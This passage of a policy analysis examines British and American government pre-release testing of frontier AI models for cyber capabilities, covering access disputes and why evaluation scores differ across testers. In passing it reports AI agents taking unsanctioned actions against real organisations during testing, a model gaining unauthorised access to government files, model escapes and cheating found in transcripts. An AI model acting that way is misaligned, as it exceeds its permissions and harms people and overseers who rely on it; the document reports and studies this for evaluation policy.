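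The two companies had launched three more models on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the Claude Opus 5.5 launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. Neither company had confirmed that when the article came out.

A senior administration official told Politico that the request was meant to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners. The official said the request was justified "because they're American companies" and that the US had followed the same policy for every new frontier model. If so, either US agencies tested GPT-6 Astra before AISI did or officials did not apply the policy consistently.

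Giving American defenders a head start is a reasonable aim, but lending a model to one allied testing agency is very different from releasing it to foreign customers. The main added risk of lending it is that someone steals it or that it escapes from the test. AISI had disclosed that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during its cyber testing. That would have been a better reason for caution than the companies' nationality, but it doesn't appear in the official's reported comments.

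The British government replied that it was still working closely with Washington, OpenAI and Anthropic. It added that AI risks cross borders and "no country can tackle them alone", according to Bloomberg's account in Business Standard. British officials played down the effect of the request, but it came at a bad time for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety. In the same week Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, evidence that American models can cause trouble for governments that had no part in testing them.

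On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. According to the Reuters summary in The Straits Times, developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Britain was meanwhile preparing to push for tougher AI security and international regulation (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI would keep its pre-release access. The Telegraph credited Narayan with lobbying for the change, and he said that a recent summit hosted by King Charles had helped by bringing ministers and technology executives together.

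Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

### What AISI has received since October

Results AISI published on 1 December showed that it was again receiving at least some models before release. It had tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November with the model's cyber safeguards off, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI launched the model about two weeks before AISI published the results.

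The test used Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range so far from the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, the range has strong security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use, with safeguards on.

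Zero Energy also shows why the length of access matters. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to solve the range, so 12 runs in a row would have taken about 185 hours, roughly twice what four days allow. AISI must have run several at once. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours, so only two runs of that length would fit back to back in four days. The 12 GPT-6.2 runs cost about $2,000 in model usage, at a median of $168 each. Time with the model was probably much scarcer than money, and access that begins the day before launch would be of little use for tests this long.

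It is unclear whether AISI has received Mythos 5.1. The December results cover only OpenAI models, and AISI wrote that it expected to test other developers' models in the future. Anthropic may not have supplied a newer model, or AISI may not have run one on Zero Energy yet. AISI seems to have had access to the earlier Mythos 5 at some point, since in October it investigated why that model had pursued an unsanctioned attack.

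It is unclear whether the June export-control directive interrupted AISI's work. Read literally, its ban on foreign nationals would have covered AISI's British staff, but there is no clear public record of AISI losing access or receiving an exemption. Any interruption would probably have been limited to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the directive didn't name Mythos Preview or any OpenAI model.

### Why voluntary access can end

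A developer that shares a model voluntarily can stop at any time without giving a reason, and its own government can persuade it to stop. In September, refusing an informal request from the White House was risky for Anthropic because the US government had recently taken two of the company's models off the market. Refusing AISI carried no legal penalty, so even a company that valued AISI's work had good reason to put the White House first.

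Developers benefit from AISI's tests, which makes a lasting break less likely. AISI found that the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models had reached the company's Critical level, and outside confirmation is worth more than another test by the company itself. AISI also helps developers find weaknesses in their safeguards before criminals do. These benefits may help explain why the two companies had shared models voluntarily for so long, though they didn't prevent the interruption in September.

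Even a short interruption matters when developers release models every few weeks. Politico's report and the Telegraph's were 17 days apart, but AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1 before the first report. If AISI can't test the strongest model, its estimate of the trend in cyber ability will be too low, and British ministers may warn hospitals and utilities less urgently than they should.

Britain also depends on these companies for cyber defence. When Narayan announced that access would continue, he also set up a task force to protect government systems and said two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible vulnerabilities. If Britain quarrelled with a developer over testing, it might therefore worry about losing tools its defenders use.

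### What a legal power would change

With a law behind it, AISI would no longer have to persuade each company, and a company that refused would need a lawful reason. Parliament could also specify a minimum testing period and require a version with the safeguards off, which voluntary arrangements may leave to negotiation. Developers might welcome some of this, because a company facing a request like the one in September could tell Washington that British law left it no choice.

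But such a law would probably apply only to models that companies offer in Britain. It would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic limited to American organisations. A strict testing duty could even encourage developers to launch later in Britain, which would leave British defenders without those models in the meantime.

The United States could also turn a request into an export control order, as it did in June. The developer would then face contradictory demands from two governments. An American company would most likely obey the US government, because the Commerce Department can cut off all its foreign customers, while a British regulator could only fine it or bar it from one market. The EU's AI Office could face the same conflict, although the EU has a larger market and can impose larger fines.

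Legal access is also of limited use without people who can run the tests. The AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web, and its work covers many risks besides hacking. AISI, which Bloomberg describes as the best-funded government-backed AI body, still needed five months and outside help to build one range. Testers also benefit when the developer's engineers are willing to help. OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions while CAISI tested GPT-5.6. A company that resented a legal demand might offer much less help.

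A right to test a model doesn't settle what happens afterwards either. The Next Web noted that it was unclear what would happen if ENISA's tests found a serious problem. ENISA can't order a model off the market, but the Commission can, so ENISA would have to pass its findings to the Commission. Its agreement with Anthropic may affect how freely it can share them.

A published agreement with the United States could give Britain some of the benefits of a law. American agencies could test each model first, within a fixed number of days, and AISI would then automatically receive the same version. This would meet the aim the US official gave in September, and AISI would know how long it had before launch. A later administration could still break the agreement, but it would have to do so publicly, which is harder than making a private request to two companies.

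## Why results from different governments may not match

Even if AISI received the same version of a model as the American agencies, the two governments could report different scores. Some differences come from access, because a government can test only the version a developer provides, and only for as long as the developer provides it. Others come from the testers, who choose the tasks, set the token budget and decide what counts as a success. To fix differences in access, governments usually need better terms from the developer. Testers can fix the other differences themselves, but only if they know how the other government's testers ran the evaluation.

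### Differences caused by access

AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, and only the later one could complete Cooling Tower, a cyber range that simulates an industrial system. If the United States had tested only the first checkpoint and Britain only the second, they would have disagreed about whether the model could attack such a system, even though each would have been right about the checkpoint it tested.

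Two governments may also mean different things by "safeguards off". CAISI distinguishes system-level safeguards, such as filters that run alongside a model, from model-level safeguards, such as the refusals a model learns in training. In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI tested three American models for comparison (Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) with their system-level safeguards disabled and their model-level safeguards active. A government that obtained a version of one of these models without refusal training might record a higher score on the same tasks. Neither CAISI nor AISI appears to have published cyber scores for the same model with safeguards on and off, so the size of the difference is unclear.

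Two governments can get different results for the same model if they allow different amounts of time for each run. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours to solve AISI's Zero Energy range. A tester who stopped each run after 36 hours would have recorded a success rate below 50%.

Results can also depend on how a government accesses a model. CAISI tested the American models through cloud services, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. It used a compressed version that stores the model's parameters less precisely, as Z.ai seems to do for its customers. To check for errors, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two science and mathematics benchmarks. It warned that tests through a developer's own service might give different results, especially for safeguards.

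### Differences caused by the testers

The token budget has the largest measured effect of any setting. Besides the rise from 2 to 14 hours at the frontier, AISI found that one recent model's time horizon grew from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the token limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million.

Governments don't even count tokens in the same way. AISI sets its limits in total tokens, while CAISI uses a weighted sum for several of its benchmarks:

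weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

An agent rereads earlier text at each step, so its total input is much larger than its unique input. For example, an attempt with 200,000 output tokens, 300,000 unique input tokens and 20 million total input tokens uses 669,000 weighted tokens, which is within CAISI's limit of 1 million for capture-the-flag tasks. If AISI counts reread text in full, the same attempt would use 20.2 million tokens, about eight times the 2.5 million it allows in its lower-budget tests.

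Such changes seem to affect comparisons between models less than they affect the scores themselves. AISI matched GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to earlier closed models using 70 tasks and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens, the matches stayed the same.

Elicitation also affects scores. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI also acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolding and token budgets. A government that put more effort into eliciting capabilities from its own country's models would unintentionally make foreign models look weaker.

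Testers also have to decide how to handle refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, and AISI tried again. A tester who counted every refusal as a failure would have given the model a lower score.

The choice of tasks can change how far apart two models appear. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench, the set of known Chrome flaws, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, they scored 70.5% and 48.4%. A government that used only ExploitBench would probably have given the two models the same access rules, while one that used only CTF-Archive-Diamond might have restricted GPT-5.5 first.

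### The international network's joint tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has tried to measure such effects directly. Its members are institutes from the European Union and nine countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three published joint exercises, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The United States did not take part in the third, and the paper found no later one.

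AISI led the hacking strand of the third exercise. Teams from Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two openly released models on two public sets of capture-the-flag tasks, InterCode and Cybench. They all started with ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Each team then changed different settings, and institutes in five places analysed the transcripts. The full report, Seah, Zheng and colleagues' *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), calls the models E and F.

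| Prompt | Model E, InterCode | Model F, InterCode | Model E, Cybench | Model F, Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.5% | 56.5% | 10.5% | 8.2% |
| Asks for step-by-step reasoning | 62.0% | 55.6% | 9.0% | – |
| Includes a worked example | 62.8% | 50.8% | 10.0% | 7.7% |

*Average success rates. A dash means that the report's text gives no figure.*

Changing the benchmark had by far the largest effect. Seah and colleagues found no statistically significant effect from changing the prompt or removing a single tool, although the network's earlier exercises had suggested that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". The third exercise covered only two models and had wide confidence intervals, so it doesn't refute the earlier finding. Even if Model F's fall from 56.5% to 50.8% was partly luck, it would have moved the model below a threshold of 55%.

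When the teams removed the tool for running Python programs, the models mostly found another way to run them and succeeded almost as often. But token use on InterCode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. With a lower token limit, removing the tool might have reduced the scores much more.

Doubling the budget to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, and both models had stopped improving before 1 million. But AISI and Irregular found that newer models, released around November 2025, could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Governments therefore can't agree on a token limit once and keep it for several years.

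The teams also varied temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Model E's average score on InterCode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings, while Model F's changed little. But the report's recommendations and UK AISI's summary both describe Model F as the sensitive one. Someone probably swapped the labels. A government that relied on the recommendations without reading the results would have adjusted the wrong model.

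Faults in the test environment caused some of the failures. In one InterCode task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. In another, the test machine couldn't download a file that people could open in an ordinary browser. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's, though the models could still have solved the tasks in other ways. Two governments with identical tasks could therefore get different scores if one connected its test machines to the internet and the other kept them offline, as testers have good reason to do after the escapes of 2026.

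Repeating each task five times reduced the uncertainty in the success rate, but going from five attempts to ten helped little.

A model's score depends on how testers combine its repeated attempts at each task. UK AISI mainly reports pass rates, and its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines one version, Pass@k, as the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Model E had an average success rate of 67.5% on InterCode, but it solved 49% of the tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. Its score would have been at least 72% under Pass@10 and at most 51% if testers had required success on every attempt. Pass@10 is closer to the situation of an attacker who can keep trying, while requiring success every time is closer to that of a company relying on the model for defence.

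Scoring is harder when no program can check the answer. In the exercise's other strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, AI judges disagreed with human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases. Capture-the-flag tasks avoid this problem, but it often affects tests of safeguards. CAISI uses AI graders to decide whether a model has fully complied with a malicious request, so two governments could report different refusal rates for identical answers.

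### One model, two scores

CAISI combines results from different tasks with a formula from educational testing, where it separates students' ability from the difficulty of exam questions:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − θ))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model succeeds half the time.

A model with ability θ = 1 has a success rate of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, on a suite where every task has difficulty b = 0. On a suite where every task has b = 2, its success rate is 1 / (1 + e), or 27%. If one government used the easier suite and another used the harder one, they could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same model exceeds a 50% threshold.

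From the two scores alone, nobody could tell whether the second government had a harder suite or a weaker version of the model. Shared "anchor" tasks, which both governments include in their tests, can separate the two explanations. Rearranging the formula gives

θ − b = ln(P / (1 − P))

Subtracting this quantity for a government's own suite from that for the anchor tasks cancels θ and leaves the difference in difficulty. The anchor tasks in the table have b = 1.

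| Government and model | Score on anchor tasks | Score on own suite | Difficulty of own suite relative to anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, model with θ = 1 | 50% | 73% | −1 |
| B, same model | 50% | 27% | +1 |
| B, weaker model with θ = 0 | 27% | 12% | +1 |

B's suite is 2 units harder than A's, and the anchor tasks show this even if B tested a weaker model. But the estimate needs many anchor tasks. If a model tries 20 of them once each and solves half, the 95% margin of error on its ability relative to the anchors is about ±0.9 units, nearly half the gap between the two suites.

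Suppose A tests the public version of the model, whose safeguards block 30% of attempts at random. The score on A's suite falls from 73% to 0.7 × 73%, or 51%. Putting 51% into the formula would give an estimated ability of about 0.05 instead of 1. If A also reported the number of blocked attempts, readers could divide 51% by 70% and recover the original score. That correction fails if the safeguards block harder attacks more often.

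The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which is only roughly true. Under this assumption, the ability gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 should be the same on any suite, but it is about 0.94 when calculated from CTF-Archive-Diamond scores and about 0.11 when calculated from ExploitBench scores. This check is rough because each suite mixes tasks of different difficulty and ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. But AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Anchor tasks should therefore test the same skills as the suites they connect.

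### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek

CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, compared three of the Chinese company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The testers ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights instead of through the company's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI found the largest gaps between the two groups in software engineering and cyber tasks.

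In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and gave each field equal weight. It again ran the model on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommended, and used the same scaffolding and weighted token budgets for every model. It then used the formula to estimate each model's overall ability, θ, and converted θ to a scale on which 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

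CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the American frontier by about eight months, while DeepSeek's own results suggested about two. AISI's cyber tests showed a lag of five months or more, depending on the test. Each figure could be accurate for the tasks it was based on. CAISI's figure covers mathematics and science as well as hacking, so a government planning its cyber defences should give more weight to AISI's.

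CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which limited its ability to choose ones that favoured American models. This matters because its duties include helping to advance American leadership in AI. Some of the benchmarks also weren't public, which made it harder for developers to train for them. But CAISI's cyber result for DeepSeek V4 Pro came from a single benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond. The model scored 32%, which CAISI estimated from a subset of the tasks, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 4.6.

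### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before its weights were public, so they had to use a hosted version. CAISI says the details of the hosting arrangement limited them to a selection of cyber tests.

On both ExploitBench and The Last Ones, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the strongest American models. The two institutes estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate has a wider confidence interval than those for other models.

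A model's result on ExploitBench depends heavily on the scoring rule. The benchmark has 16 flags for increasingly serious stages of an attack, and CAISI reports the share a model captures, which was 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that neither model gained full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks. A government that counted only full control would have given both models the same score, zero.

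The published joint assessment mentions no disagreement between the institutes. It presents a single set of results, so readers can't tell whether two teams working separately would have got the same scores. It gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's own earlier report on the model, dated 8 July, gives 21.4%. Chance or a change in the set-up might explain a gap of this size. CAISI's report gives a limit of 300 messages per task, but readers can't check whether that changed because the joint assessment gives no token or message limit for ExploitBench.

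AISI planned to run Kimi K3 on its capture-the-flag suite once the weights were public. By late October AISI's blog listed no such results.

### How to make results comparable

The most direct way to correct for differences between suites is to use anchor tasks, which are tasks that every government runs. Governments could start with ExploitBench because anyone can run it. But GPT-6 Astra has scored 100% on it, so it can't link tests of the strongest models. If a model has memorised some of these public tasks but none of a government's private ones, using the public tasks as anchors will also make the private suite look harder than it is. A private set of anchors that governments exchange and regularly replace would work better.

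Anchors don't correct for differences in access. If one government's version of a model has safeguards that block 30% of attempts, both its anchor score and its own score fall, which makes the estimate of difficulty unreliable. Governments need to use the same configuration for the anchors or at least report blocked attempts.

Governments could also each run the same open-weight model on their own suite and compare the results. Everyone can download the same file, so they would all test the same checkpoint and wouldn't need the developer's permission. AISI and CAISI have in effect begun to do this. Their estimates for GLM-5.2 broadly agree, and both found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than Claude Opus 4.6. This method shows little about how the suites compare for the strongest models, because open-weight models still fail many of the harder tasks.

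Joint runs remove many differences at once, and the Kimi K3 assessment shows that two governments can complete a joint run within days. But when teams use the same tasks and software, any mistakes in them affect both teams' results. It would be better for the two sides to run the tests separately first and then compare transcripts, at least for a sample of tasks. Joint runs also take staff time that small institutes may not have.

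Reporting a minimum set of test conditions takes less work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026. The guidance is for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses, according to an Australian government page, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The United States took part in the earlier discussions, and CAISI (2026) has drafted its own practices for benchmark tests. When AISI described the network's discussions in February, members had not yet agreed on how to test whole AI systems, as opposed to models. This matters for cyber results because the filters that block attacks are part of the system.

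Such a report should show, where possible, how success changes across the full range of tokens used. AISI says it now tests frontier models at several token budgets and reports how reliable they are at each. A minimum report lets officials see when two tests aren't equivalent, though it can't make them equivalent.

The most ambitious remedy is recognition, where one government accepts another's result instead of repeating the test. This would help countries that can't get access to a model or can't afford to build cyber ranges. It would also spread errors, because fewer people would repeat the work and notice a faulty task or swapped labels. Governments could limit the damage by recognising results only for decisions that are easy to reverse. The EU's AI Office, for example, could treat an AISI finding as enough reason to question a developer but run its own test before restricting a model.

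A government can also recognise another government's measurement without accepting its threshold. Britain and the United States could agree that a model completes a cyber range in 60% of attempts and still disagree about whether that justifies delaying the model's release.

### When one side's tasks are classified

The NSA can't give its classified tasks to most foreign testers, but it could run unclassified anchor tasks on its own systems and share those scores. If AISI's scores on the same tasks were much lower for the same model, the two sides would know to check whether AISI had tested a different checkpoint, tested with safeguards active or used weaker elicitation. The NSA could also use the anchor tasks to work out how AISI's suite compares with its own. By keeping that comparison secret, it could use British results without revealing the American threshold to Britain.

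Much of a minimum report would reveal nothing about the tasks. The executive order classifies the benchmarking process, so officials would have to decide to release these details. They could share them with allied governments without publishing them.

| Test condition | Could the NSA share it without revealing its tasks? |
|---|---|
| Model version and dates of testing | Yes, though perhaps only in confidence before a release |
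| Which safeguards were active, and how many attempts they blocked | Yes |
| Token limit and method of counting | Yes |
| Scaffolding, prompts and tools | In general terms, because some tools may be secret |
| Attempts per task and scoring rule | Yes |
| Faults and cheating found in transcripts | Numbers, but not most examples |
| Difficulty relative to anchor tasks | Possibly, but this could help others infer the threshold |

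To run the classified tasks jointly, governments would need foreign staff with the right clearances. Britain might manage this through its intelligence partnership with the United States, but it would be much harder for the EU's AI Office, which serves 27 countries. Joint runs on unclassified tasks are easier, and AISI and CAISI have already carried them out.

Full recognition is the least suitable remedy here. If the NSA told Britain only that a model had crossed the agency's threshold, British officials would have to accept the result without knowing what the model had done or under what conditions. They could reasonably respond by testing the model urgently or warning hospitals early, but they would need their own evidence to justify a costly restriction in public.
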